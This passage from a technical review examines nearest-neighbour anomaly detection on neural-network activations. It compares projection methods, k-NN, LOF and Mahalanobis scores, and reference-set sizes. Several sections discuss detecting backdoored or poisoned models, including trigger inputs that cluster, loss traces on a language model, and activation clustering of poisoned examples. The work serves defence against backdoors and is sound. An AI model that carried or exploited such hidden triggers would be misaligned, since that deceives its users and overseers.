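The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, proved in 1984, explains why this can work. For any $n$ points, a projection exists that keeps every squared distance between them within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$, provided that

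$$m\ \ge\ \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}.$$

The bound does not depend on the original dimension $d$ and grows only with the logarithm of $n$. For 1,000 points and $\varepsilon=0.3$, it gives $27.6/0.036$, or about 770 dimensions. Squared distances may then be off by up to 30%, so distances may be up to 16% too short or 14% too long. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 5,900 dimensions, more than twice as many as in a 2,560-entry vector.

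The bound is strict because it must hold for every pair at once. A single squared distance has a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/m}$, which is 10% for $m = 200$ dimensions. An error of this size may be acceptable when neighbours lie at clearly different distances, but not when the contrast is 0.09, because it can then easily change which vectors are nearest.

Random projection also can't remove noise, because it approximately preserves all distances, including the contributions of uninformative directions. An anomaly that was hard to detect before the projection is still hard to detect afterwards. Random projection saves memory and time, and it needs no clean data for fitting. It also doesn't favour directions in which clean data vary, so it doesn't systematically discard low-variance directions as PCA does. Any standardising has to come first, because the projection mixes low-variance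 and high-variance coordinates.

### UMAP

PCA and random projection multiply every vector by a fixed matrix. UMAP instead builds a graph of which points are neighbours and searches for a low-dimensional map that fits it. Yang (2026), in *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph*, describes the procedure:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of each point in the original space. The setting n_neighbors fixes how many.
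2. Give the link from point $i$ to its neighbour $j$ the weight $\exp(-\max(0,d_{ij}-\rho_i)/\sigma_i)$, where $d_{ij}$ is their distance and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour. Choose $\sigma_i$ so that the weights of the links from $i$ add up to the base-2 logarithm of n_neighbors.
3. Merge the weights $a$ and $b$ of the links in the two directions between a pair into $a+b-ab$.
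4. Compute a starting map from the eigenvectors of the graph.
5. Repeatedly pull linked points together and push randomly chosen pairs apart, in smaller and smaller steps.

Raising UMAP's n_neighbors setting trades fine local detail for a smoother picture of the whole. A high value can be harmful when there are few clean examples. If a rare kind of clean input has only five examples and n_neighbors is 15, most of their links must lead to other kinds. The min_dist setting controls how tightly points may pack on the map, so it affects the distances a nearest-neighbour score would measure there. The output usually has two dimensions for plotting, but a detector can use more.

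The pushes and pulls that fit the map are random, so different seeds give different maps of the same data. A threshold computed on one map may not work on another. The builder should therefore save the fitted map and check that clean inputs receive similar scores under a few other seeds.

The standard UMAP software places a new input on an existing map by first finding its nearest stored vectors in the original space. It starts the input at a weighted average of those vectors' map positions, then adjusts it over a few rounds, pulling it towards its neighbours and pushing it away from other points. Because the neighbour search still uses the original space, UMAP doesn't save search time or avoid the problem of distances being too similar to one another.

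This also tends to pull anomalies towards clean clusters. Suppose a clean input has stored neighbours at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, while an anomaly has them at 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4. Step 2 subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour, leaving 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in both cases, so their outgoing links have the same weights. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. The software uses a slightly different formula for inputs added later, but it also starts them among their neighbours. An anomaly whose nearest stored vectors all belong to one cluster therefore starts inside that cluster.

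Some anomalies will still end up away from the clean data on the map. An input whose neighbours belong to different clusters may land in the gap between them. When UMAP maps all the inputs together, a lone anomaly is also pulled less strongly towards its neighbours than a clean input is, because few clean points have it as a neighbour. Similar anomalies can be neighbours of one another and form a separate cluster. But a large distance in the original space does not always become a large distance on the map, which is a serious drawback for a detector that scores inputs one at a time.

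In *Calculating the Credibility of Test Samples at Inference*, Lehmann and Ebner (2022) reduced each layer's activations to 50 dimensions with PCA and then to two with UMAP, and divided the resulting map into clusters. They applied the stored UMAP projection to each new input and scored it by which classes of training images shared its cluster at each layer, not by distances on the map. For a network that reads house numbers, their method took 79 seconds on the clean test images, compared with 1,138 seconds for Papernot and McDaniel's nearest-neighbour method. The difference doesn't show that projection speeds up neighbour searches, because they replaced the search with clusters.

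### UMAP on a whole batch

The offline detector of Keenan and colleagues measures nearest-neighbour distances on a UMAP map of loss traces rather than activations. To produce each trace, they make a long series of small random changes to the network's weights and record the loss on the input after each change, treating the network's original prediction as the correct answer. In the image tests, this gives 1,750 numbers per input. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, the same weight changes should affect both, so their traces should rise and fall together.

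The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the correlation between the loss traces of every pair of inputs, trusted and test inputs alike.
2. Turn each correlation into a distance by subtracting it from 1.
3. Set the distance to infinity for pairs with the same predicted class. Some weight changes affect every input of a class in the same way, which would make them look more similar than they are.
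4. Run UMAP on these distances.
5. Score each test input by its average distance on the map to the $k=10$ nearest trusted inputs.

UMAP maps the test inputs together with the trusted ones, so an input's score depends on the other inputs in its batch, and each new batch needs a new map. The description of the procedure gives no values for n_neighbors, min_dist or the output dimension, so anyone reproducing it has to choose them.

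The third step complicates Keenan and colleagues' explanation that offline detection does better because triggered inputs cluster together. All their image attacks aim at the same class, so successfully triggered inputs have the same predicted class and can't be direct neighbours. Any clustering among them must be indirect, for example through shared neighbours.

They also offer a theory, similar to the PCA example, of why the traces reveal backdoors. A backdoor that leaves normal accuracy intact should rely mostly on directions in weight space that have little effect on clean predictions. They checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights that reads handwritten digits, using the loss gradient, which shows how the loss responds to small weight changes. It took 208 directions to capture 90% of the gradient's energy for clean inputs and 1,605 for triggered inputs. The result concerns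 weights in one tiny network, but it is consistent with the idea that anomalies can lie where clean data show little activity.

On a language model with about two billion weights, computing the traces took about 12 seconds per input, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations. In tests on small photographs, the UMAP score worked better than an online score from the same traces for far-OOD images, but less well for near-OOD ones.

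### Whether projecting improves detection

The largest reported gain comes from changing how the network is trained. In Ghosal and colleagues' subspace nearest neighbour method, the network computes its score for each class from only the features that contribute most to that score. After training, the detector measures ordinary nearest-neighbour distances between normalised activations.

For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, training with only a subset of the features for each class reduced the average FPR95 from 47.21% to 31.25% without lowering the network's accuracy. Using a quarter of the features per class worked best. Using only 5% made detection worse than that, but still better than with ordinary training. This fits the trade-off between noise and lost information in the paper's bound.

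The choice of features mattered as much as the number used. When the network used a random quarter of them, FPR95 was 42.21%. With the least relevant quarter, it was 63.96%, much worse than with all of them. The distance formula still uses the whole activation vector, so the gain comes from better features rather than a shorter vector. A defender who receives a finished network can't get this gain by projecting the activations onto fewer dimensions afterwards.

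Galesso and colleagues found that the benefit of fewer dimensions depends on the network. They trained versions of two image networks, ConvNeXt (convolutional) and ViT (a transformer), with different numbers of feature dimensions. Both have 384 by default. ConvNeXt detected unknown objects much better with fewer, whereas ViT did best with all 384.

At the default size, nearest-neighbour distance also detected unknown objects much better with ViT than with ConvNeXt, with average precision of 79.47% against 40.89% on a collection of road photographs. Vector length can't explain this gap. Galesso and colleagues attribute part of it to transformers computing their features in separate groups. When they divided ConvNeXt's 384 features into three independently computed groups, its detection improved too. However, these changes required retraining, as in Ghosal and colleagues' work.

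Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, takes all the training examples that a trained network assigns to one class, reduces their last-layer activations to ten dimensions, and splits them into two clusters. To find out whether a cluster is poisoned, the researchers train a new network without it and see how that network labels the removed examples. Legitimate examples mostly keep their label, while poisoned ones mostly revert to their original class. When 10% of the examples in each class of handwritten digits were poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from legitimate examples with 99.97% accuracy. The same procedure on raw pixels reached 58.6%.

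For the projection, they used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. They report that it was more effective than PCA, which looks for the directions with the most variance, but give no figures. Six, ten and fourteen components worked about equally well. Perhaps ICA did better because a direction that separates two groups has an unusual, two-peaked distribution, which ICA can detect even if the variance is modest.

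This success probably doesn't carry over to a purely clean reference set. Chen and colleagues fitted the projection to data that contained the poisoned examples, so the difference between poisoned and legitimate examples could influence the components. A clean reference set doesn't contain that difference. ICA is unlikely to solve this problem, because the usual software first reduces the data with PCA, which discards the same low-variance directions.

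Sjögren and Trygg came closest to directly testing the projection of a finished network's activations, although they used the Mahalanobis distance instead of nearest neighbours. On average, the distance inside the reduced surface scored about 0.02 lower in area under the precision-recall curve than the distance in the full space. But when the part-of-speech network had to recognise words from tweets, the full-space distance failed completely, while the distance inside the surface and the residual both reached at least 0.8.

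There is therefore no strong reason to reduce dimensions by default. When the reference set is small and contains only clean inputs, it seems safest to start with all dimensions of the normalised vectors and to try PCA as an alternative, always with the PCA residual as a second score. UMAP is better suited to inspecting a batch than to scoring single inputs.

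## Scoring an input by its distance to clean neighbours

Once the vectors are ready, the detector scores each input $z$ by $r_k(z)$, its distance to the k-th nearest stored vector, or by its average distance to the $k$ nearest. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, treat both scores as cases of one formula, where $z_{(1)},\dots,z_{(k)}$ are the nearest stored vectors in order of distance:

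$$\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert z-z_{(i)}\rVert^{q}\right)^{1/q}.$$

With $q=1$ this is the average. As $q$ grows, the longest distance dominates, and in the limit the formula gives the k-th distance.

The choice between the two scores usually matters little. Gu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them over 23 real data sets, and the two scores performed about equally well in Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests. There are exceptions, such as a set of handwritten digits on which the k-th distance had an AUROC of 0.84 and the average only 0.54. Gu and colleagues searched for anomalies within a single mixed collection, so similar anomalies could be one another's neighbours. A few very short distances would then pull down the average but not the k-th distance, which may explain the gap. Anomalies can't be one another's neighbours if the reference set contains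 only clean data.

### What k does

Suppose the reference set has five clean points. Four are the corners of a square, at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the fifth is far away at (5,5). Input A is at (0.5, 0.5), in the middle of the square, and input B is at (5, 6), just above the fifth point.

| k | A, k-th distance | B, k-th distance | A, average | B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
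| 2 | 0.71 | 6.40 | 0.71 | 3.70 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 7.21 | 0.71 | 5.42 |
| 5 | 6.36 | 7.81 | 1.84 | 5.90 |

With $k=1$, B looks normal because its score of 1 equals the distance between adjacent corners of the square. With $k=2$, the score is the distance to B's second-nearest neighbour instead of to the point at (5,5), and it rises to 6.40.

That jump is an improvement if the point at (5,5) is an anomaly that was included in the reference set by mistake, because $k=2$ would catch similar anomalies that $k=1$ would miss. But if the point is the only stored example of a rare, legitimate kind of input, B is probably legitimate too, and $k=2$ causes a false alarm. The distances are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which case applies.

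If the reference set has $m$ examples of a rare kind of input, any $k$ above $m$ makes the detector use neighbours of other kinds, which may be far away. But anomalies in the reference set call for a larger $k$. Gu and colleagues' guarantee requires $k/n$ to exceed the share of anomalies in the set, where $n$ is the set's size. If 10 of 1,000 stored examples are copies of the same anomaly, another copy scores zero at $k=10$, so $k$ has to be at least 11. The detector may then also flag legitimate inputs of any kind with ten or fewer examples.

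With $k=5$, the k-th distance hardly separates A from B, because both neighbourhoods cover the whole reference set. The average of the five distances still separates them, because four of A's five are short.

The effect of changing $k$ is often mild in larger sets. *Back to the Basics* (Kuan and Mueller, 2022) scored images by their average cosine distance to the nearest training images. In most of its tests, AUROC hardly changed between $k=5$ and $k=100$. The largest drop was from 0.951 to 0.911, for a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits.

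### Why distance measures density

A large distance to the k-th neighbour means that clean inputs are rare near the input being scored. To see this, let $p(z)$ be the density of clean inputs at $z$. A ball of radius $r$ around $z$ has volume $c\,r^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $c$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (2 in one dimension, $\pi$ in two). If the density is nearly constant inside the ball, a new clean input falls into it with probability about $p(z)\,c\,r^d$.

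Now expand the ball until it just reaches the k-th neighbour, so that $r=r_k(z)$. It then holds $k$ of the $n$ stored vectors, which is a share of $k/n$. Setting this share equal to the probability gives

$$p(z)\approx\frac{k}{n\,c\,r_k(z)^{d}} .$$

In the five-point example with $k=2$, the estimated density is 0.25 at A and 0.003 at B. Since $k$, $n$, $c$ and $d$ are the same for every input, sorting inputs from the longest distance to the shortest is the same as sorting them from the lowest estimated density to the highest, so the detector doesn't need the values of $c$ or $d$. The course notes *density estimation* point out that these estimates don't integrate to 1, as a true probability density would, but this is harmless when only their order matters.

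The derivation assumes that the density is nearly constant inside the ball, which is more accurate when $k$ is small. But a smaller $k$ also makes $k/n$ a less reliable estimate of the probability that a point falls in the ball. The relative error of this estimate is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 32% for $k=10$ and 10% for $k=100$.

If the activations vary in only a few directions, $d$ should be their intrinsic dimension rather than the length of the vector. Vectors with $m$ entries normalised to length 1 lie on a sphere, so $d$ is at most $m-1$. A modest difference in distance can mean a large difference in density. With $d=10$, doubling the distance divides the density estimate by 1,024.

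Sun and colleagues use this link to density to justify their detector. If we knew the densities of clean and anomalous inputs and the share of each, the best possible rule would be to calculate the probability that an input is clean and flag the input when this probability falls below a chosen level. They prove that, with a suitable threshold, the k-th-neighbour detector makes the same decisions as this rule does with estimated densities. The detector can therefore do worse than the best possible rule when the estimates are poor, as they can be in high dimensions.

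The theorem also assumes that anomalies never fall inside the region where clean inputs are dense, and are equally likely to fall anywhere outside it. Sun and colleagues chose this assumption to avoid presupposing anything about what the anomalies are like. If anomalies are spread evenly, places differ only in their density of clean inputs, so it makes sense to flag the places with the lowest density first.

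Real anomalies often violate this assumption. The dogs that a network processed much like cats fell inside the dense region. Inputs with the same backdoor trigger tend to cluster, so they aren't spread evenly either. If they cluster where clean inputs are moderately common, the best rule would flag that area before emptier ones, but the nearest-neighbour detector flags the emptier ones first.

Gu and colleagues assume almost nothing about how anomalies are distributed, except that clean and anomalous inputs occupy separate regions. Under some further conditions on the clean data, the detector misjudges clean inputs only near the edge of their region. The band where these errors occur widens as the anomalies get closer to the clean region.

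### When clean data are denser in some places than in others

The basic score uses one threshold for all inputs, which works poorly if some kinds of clean input are tightly packed and others are spread out. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this problem with a sparse cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster of 100, and an outlier just outside the dense one. If the outlier is closer to the dense cluster than the sparse cluster's points are to one another, any distance threshold that flags it will also flag many points in the sparse cluster.

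Their local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours:

1. For each neighbour $o$, take the larger of two distances, the one from $z$ to $o$ and the one from $o$ to its own k-th neighbour. This smooths out random variation among very short distances.
2. Average these values over the $k$ neighbours and take the inverse. Call this the local density $\ell(z)$.
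3. Calculate the local density of each neighbour in the same way, and average the ratios:

$$\mathrm{LOF}(z)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\ell(z_{(i)})}{\ell(z)} .$$

Points deep inside a cluster have a LOF near 1, whether the cluster is dense or sparse. Suppose the typical distance in step 1 is 0.1 for points in the dense cluster and 1 for points in the sparse one. An input that lies 0.5 from its neighbours in the dense cluster has a LOF of about 5, while one that lies 1 from its neighbours in the sparse cluster has a LOF of about 1. The second input would rank as more anomalous by plain distance.

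In Gu and colleagues' tests on 23 data sets, LOF was the only one of six methods that did clearly worse than the others. But it beat nearest-neighbour distance on three data sets with more than 600 dimensions, for example with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.72 on one set of letters. LOF can also miss anomalies that form a cluster, because their neighbours are equally isolated, though this matters less when all the stored neighbours are clean.

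Duplicates are a greater concern for the detector described here. If a stored example has at least $k$ exact copies, its local density is infinite, and if it has near-copies, a tiny harmless difference can produce a huge score. A reference set of prompts written from the same template could easily contain such copies, so anyone using LOF should remove duplicates first.

Clean data can also be uneven in direction. The k-NNN score, which Nizan and Tal, in *k-NNN*, propose, takes this into account by looking at the neighbours of each neighbour. For every stored vector $z_i$, the builder runs PCA on its own nearest stored vectors and keeps the resulting directions $v_{ij}$ and variances $e_{ij}$. The score is then

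$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j}\frac{\left|(z-z_{(i)})\cdot v_{ij}\right|}{\sqrt{e_{ij}}} ,$$

where $v_{ij}$ and $e_{ij}$ now belong to the $i$-th neighbour of $z$. If the neighbour's surroundings have a standard deviation of 1 along a line and 0.1 across it, a step of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the score along the line and 5 across it. This is the reverse of an ordinary PCA projection, which discards the low-variance directions.

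A few neighbours can't determine all the directions of a long vector, so Nizan and Tal group correlated coordinates into short blocks and run PCA on each block. As with standardising, setting a minimum for the variances seems wise.

They tested k-NNN on MVTec, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects and materials, some with defects. The reference sets were small, with about 240 clean training images for each of the 15 categories. With features from a ResNet-18, replacing the plain nearest-neighbour score with k-NNN raised the mean AUROC from 0.819 to 0.934. The gains were smaller in two more elaborate detection systems, from 0.854 to 0.913 and from 0.854 to 0.895. On a set of clothing images, the score rose only from 0.935 to 0.936.

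### Using the classifier's labels or confidence

An input can lie close to clean examples and still get a prediction that doesn't match their labels. Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours is designed for this case. It finds the input's $k$ nearest neighbours at each of the $L$ layers and counts how many of these $kL$ neighbours have a different label from the one under consideration.

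The method turns this count into a measure called credibility, as Papernot and Frosst explain. The builder first calculates the same count for each example in a calibration set of labelled clean data. An input's credibility is the share of calibration examples with a higher count, meaning more disagreement among their neighbours. If the input's count is 12 and only 6 of 200 calibration examples exceed it, its credibility is 3%. The method predicts the label with the highest credibility, so its prediction can differ from the network's.

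On traffic signs with adversarial changes, the network was more than 90% confident in most of its answers, while credibility was mostly around 20%. Inputs that trigger a backdoor might similarly get high confidence but low credibility. If early layers still process a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign, its neighbours there would be labelled "stop sign" even though the network's answer is "speed limit". But the count doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are, so an input unlike anything in the training data can still have high credibility if its nearest neighbours happen to share a label. The method also needs labels, which open-ended text generation doesn't provide.

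Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, address a different gap. If a classifier knows cats and dogs, a picture of a fox may fall in the narrow space between them, close to both, where nearest-neighbour distance has difficulty detecting it. The classifier's confidence is often low there, but it can be far too high for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. Their method, NNGuide, multiplies the two signals:

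$$S(z)=s(z)\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_{(i)}\cos\!\left(z_{(i)},z\right).$$

Here $s(z)$ is the classifier's confidence in the new input, $s_{(i)}$ is its confidence in a stored example, and the neighbours are the $k$ examples with the largest $s_{(i)}\cos(z_{(i)},z)$. A high $S$ means the input looks normal.

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, NNGuide lowered the average FPR95 to 27.81%, compared with 42.73% for nearest-neighbour distance alone and 40.01% for confidence alone. It used only 1% of the training images as its reference set. However, the confidence term could make backdoors harder to detect. A network can be very confident in the answer that a trigger causes, as with the Post-it note in *BadNets*, and multiplying by a high confidence makes such an input look more normal.

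### Mahalanobis distance

The main rival score replaces the stored examples with a fitted distribution. In its usual form for classifiers, the builder calculates the mean $\mu_c$ of the clean vectors in each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the spread around those means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest mean:

$$M(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

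If the clean data has no labels, the builder can use one mean for all of it. Relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant meant to help with near-OOD inputs, subtracts the score that $z$ gets under a single distribution fitted to all classes together.

The score assumes that each class follows a normal distribution and that all classes have the same spread. Nearest-neighbour distance assumes neither, but it needs stored examples near every legitimate kind of input. The five-point example shows what can go wrong when a normal distribution doesn't fit the data. With one mean for all five points, the distant point at (5,5) stretches the distribution along the diagonal. The empty spot at (3,3) is then 0.88 units from the mean (the square root of $M$), while the clean corners (1,0) and (0,1) are 1.66 units away, so the empty spot looks more typical than two of the clean points. Nearest-neighbour distance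 with $k=1$ gives (3,3) a score of 2.83, which clearly marks it as unusual.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the activations in each class were normally distributed and rejected this at the 5% level. The rejection alone is weak evidence of a large departure from normality, because with thousands of examples such a test can reject even a good approximation. Müller and Hein measured how much the spread of each class differs from the shared spread. On their scale, where 0 is perfect agreement, the deviation was 0.26 for a network on which the Mahalanobis score did poorly and 0.05 for one on which it did well. Dividing each activation vector by its length lowered the deviation of 0.26 to 0.12, which helps explain why normalisation improves the Mahalanobis score.

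When the Gaussian does fit, it should need less data. *Lecture 6* (Chen, 2025) compares a fitted model of the right form with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each data point and adds them up. In one dimension, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1}$ for the fitted model and $n^{-4/5}$ for the kernel estimate, so a hundred times more data cuts the error by a factor of 100 for the fitted model and about 40 for the kernel estimate. In $d$ dimensions the usual rate for the kernel estimate is $n^{-4/(4+d)}$, so with $d=10$ the factor is only 3.7. The nearest-neighbour density estimate works much like a kernel estimate whose bumps adapt their width, so it has a similar problem in high dimensions.

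This advantage depends on being able to estimate the covariance matrix reliably. For vectors with 2,560 entries, the matrix has about 3.3 million distinct values, and an estimate from only 200 clean examples has no inverse. The builder has to reduce the dimensions first or use shrinkage. *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (2024) cites a case in medical imaging where reducing the dimensions before calculating the Mahalanobis distance greatly improved detection. With a few hundred examples, a Gaussian is most promising if the clean data form one compact group in a modest number of dimensions. If the data form several unlabelled groups, nearest neighbours are the safer choice.

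Computation time is seldom the deciding factor in whether to use nearest-neighbour scoring. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, it took about 10 milliseconds per image, including the network's own computation, while Mahalanobis scoring took 36. *ReMaD* (2026) notes, however, that comparing each input with individual stored examples can require a lot of computation for large data sets.

### How the two scores compare in tests

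In 2022, Sun and colleagues got better results with nearest-neighbour distance than with Mahalanobis distance or LOF. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average FPR95 was 29.15% for nearest-neighbour distance and 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance. With contrastive training, the figures were 11.07% and 16.52%. They tested LOF only with contrastive training, where its figure was 40.06%.

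The averages combine very different results for different types of anomaly. With standard training, Mahalanobis distance accepted 9.24% of pictures of house numbers, while nearest neighbours accepted 27.97%. For pictures of scenes, Mahalanobis distance accepted 83.50% and nearest neighbours 47.84%. The comparison may also have been uneven, because Sun and colleagues normalised the vectors for their own score, while the conventional Mahalanobis score uses unnormalised vectors.

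Later benchmarks give conflicting results. The table shows AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD images in three of them: *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which covers several standard image collections; *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), which covers medical images; and *ICONIC-444* (2026), which uses a new collection of 3.1 million images.

| Test | Nearest neighbours, near / far | Mahalanobis, near / far | Relative Mahalanobis, near / far |
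|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenOOD v1.5*, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.92 |
| *OpenOOD v1.5*, ImageNet | 0.71 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
| *OpenMIBOOD*, one medical test | 0.62 / 0.90 | 0.63 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.61 |
| *ICONIC-444* | 0.84 / 0.92 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.83 / 0.85 |

Nearest-neighbour distance does well throughout, though relative Mahalanobis distance is better for near-OOD images on ImageNet. Relative Mahalanobis distance is the least dependable of the three methods, however, because it was barely better than guessing on near-OOD medical images. On ICONIC-444, whether nearest-neighbour distance beats Mahalanobis distance depends on the threshold. When the detectors must accept 95% of clean images, nearest-neighbour distance misses 29.1% of anomalies on average, compared with 32.3% for Mahalanobis distance. When they must accept 99%, the miss rates are 49.4% and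 48.7%.

In Müller and Hein's comparison of 44 ImageNet networks, by contrast, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 48.9% and NNGuide 44.8%, both worse than Mahalanobis distance with normalisation (34.9%) or without it (42.5%). Mahalanobis distance beat nearest neighbours on all 44 networks with normalisation and on 35 without it.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the networks. The ImageNet row from OpenOOD v1.5 describes a single ResNet-50. According to *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), the Mahalanobis score's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet is 0.55 for a ResNet-50 but 0.79 for a ViT and 0.75 for a Swin, both transformers. The training recipe matters too. Müller and Hein's standard ResNet-50 classifies images more accurately than the one in OpenOOD v1.5 (80.9% against 76.2%), and plain Mahalanobis distance beat nearest neighbours on it, with an FPR95 of 49.5% against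 67.8%. A result for one network is therefore weak evidence about another, even if the two have the same architecture.

Normalised Mahalanobis distance has a better record than nearest-neighbour distance on modern image classifiers with labelled training data. Mahalanobis distance also did better on Hofmann and colleagues' news summariser, where it used no class labels. But Müller and Hein estimated their class means and covariance from more than a million labelled images, so their results don't show which score would do better with 200 unlabelled ones.

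## How many clean examples the reference set needs

Few defenders have a million labelled images, and many have only a few hundred inputs they trust. A smaller reference set has more widely spaced examples, so clean inputs lie farther from their nearest neighbours. It also lacks some rare but legitimate kinds of input. Theory and experiments suggest that these gaps can do a lot of harm, while the wider spacing often does little.

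### How distances grow as the set shrinks

Rearranging the formula for the estimated density gives the typical distance from a clean input to its k-th neighbour:

$$r_k(z)\approx\left(\frac{k}{n\,c\,p(z)}\right)^{1/d}.$$

With $k$ fixed, making the reference set 100 times smaller multiplies this distance by $100^{1/d}$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. The distance becomes ten times as long if $d$ is 2, but only 58% longer if $d$ is 10 and 10% longer if $d$ is 50.

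Longer distances are a problem only if they make clean inputs harder to tell from anomalies. Suppose clean inputs typically lie 0.5 from their k-th neighbour, and an anomaly differs from a typical clean input by 0.7 in a direction in which clean data don't vary. By Pythagoras, the anomaly is 0.86 from its k-th neighbour, 72% farther than a clean input. If the reference set shrinks by a factor of 100 and $d$ is 10, the clean distance rises to 0.79 and the anomaly's to 1.06, which is still 33% farther. The anomaly would be 62% farther with $d=50$ and 1% farther with $d=2$.

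When the data are high-dimensional, shrinking or growing the reference set changes the distance to the nearest neighbours only slightly. In $d$ dimensions, halving that distance takes $2^d$ times as many examples, which is four times as many for $d=2$ and 1,024 times as many for $d=10$.

The builder can also reduce $k$ along with $n$. If both fall by the same factor, the typical distance stays the same, but the density estimate becomes noisier. Its relative error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 3% for $k=1{,}000$ and 32% for $k=10$. But the detector compares distances, which depend only on the d-th root of the density. Their relative error is about $1/(d\sqrt{k})$, or 3% for $k=10$ and $d=10$, which is small compared with the 33% gap in the example.

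*Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* (2020) gives a bound on the largest error of the density estimate anywhere in the space. For $d>2$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{2/d}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{k}} .$$

The first term arises because the density isn't quite constant inside the ball that reaches the $k$-th neighbour. The second is noise. The best $k$ balances the two and grows roughly as $n^{4/(d+4)}$. With $d=10$, if the reference set is 100 times smaller, the best $k$ is about 3.7 times smaller and the error at that $k$ roughly doubles.

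### What it takes to guarantee accurate distances

The detector has to score inputs that aren't in its reference set. Gu and colleagues show that guaranteeing accurate distances for such inputs takes more data than for points already in the collection. The ball around an input that just reaches its k-th neighbour holds a share $k/n$ of the stored examples, but it may hold a different share of all the clean inputs that could arrive. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the two shares differ by at most

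$$\beta^2+\beta\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}},\qquad \beta=\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}\left((m+1)\ln 2n+\ln\frac{8}{\delta}\right)},$$

wherever the input lies. Here $m$ is the number of entries in each vector.

Suppose $k/n$ is 5% and the builder wants 95% confidence that the shares differ by no more than five percentage points. Solving for $n$ gives about 26,000 examples for vectors with ten entries and about nine million for vectors with 2,560. For points already in the collection, the corresponding bound doesn't depend on $m$, and about 4,800 examples are enough.

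Detectors often work with far fewer examples than the bound requires, because the bound has to hold for the worst possible input and for a very broad range of distributions. The bound still gives a reason to use projection, since the required number of examples grows roughly in proportion to $m$. This reasoning applies to a projection that doesn't depend on the reference set, such as a random one, but not directly to PCA fitted to the same examples.

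### Covering every kind of clean input

Gu and colleagues' conditions for separating clean inputs from anomalies lead to a simple rule for the size of a purely clean reference set. Let $\eta$ be the smallest distance between any possible clean input and any anomaly. Every anomaly then scores at least $\eta$. A clean input scores less than $\eta$ if at least $k$ stored examples lie closer to it than that. If a share $\pi$ of all clean inputs lies that close, the set needs about

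$$n\approx\frac{k}{\pi}$$

examples, plus some allowance for chance.

The share $\pi$ is smallest for rare kinds of input that resemble nothing else, such as prompts in a language few users speak. If such a kind makes up 1% of clean inputs, a random set of 50 examples has a 61% chance of containing none of it ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). With 250 examples, the chance falls to about 8%.

With $k=10$, the reference set should include about ten examples of a kind of input that makes up 1% of clean data. A set of about 1,000 examples includes ten on average, but almost half the time it has fewer. A 95% chance of at least ten takes about 1,570 examples. With $k=1$, one example of the kind is enough, and a set of 299 has a 95% chance of including one.

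Real inputs usually include many rare kinds. If 20 kinds each make up 1% of inputs, a random set of 250 examples has only about an 18% chance of including all of them. Now suppose that 300 kinds each make up 0.1% of a service's clean inputs, or 30% in total. With 200 random examples, about 25% of all clean inputs belong to kinds with no stored example. That share falls to 11% with 1,000 examples and 0.2% with 5,000.

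These unfamiliar inputs also make anomalies harder to catch. If they make up 25% of clean inputs and lie far from every stored example, a false alarm rate of 5% requires a threshold high enough to accept most of them. The detector will then also accept anomalies at similar distances.

A biased selection can also leave out a common kind of input. In Ronchetti's tests, the part of kNNGuard that uses activations had an AUROC of only 0.513 to 0.598 on long prompts when its bank held only short ones.

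*SAGE* (2026), a method for removing poisoned examples from training data, also provides some evidence. It classifies an image by averaging over labelled reference images, giving more weight to similar ones. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 0.517 with 22 reference images, 0.639 with 100 and 0.735 with 200. The 22 images covered only about a fifth of the 100 classes, so most test images had no reference image of their own class. Accuracy fell to 0.687 with 500 images, so class coverage can't fully explain the differences in accuracy. The experiment measured classification rather than anomaly detection, and the reference images it varied were also used to train the network that computes the features.

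### Experiments with image classifiers

Sun and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with random samples of 1%, 10% and 50% of the training images. They tried ten values of $k$ and averaged over five random seeds. For the network with contrastive training, FPR95 was 39.18% with 1% of the images and $k$ = 10, and 38.47% with all the images and $k$ = 1,000. For the network without contrastive training, it was 54.32% with 1% of the images and 54.68% with all of them.

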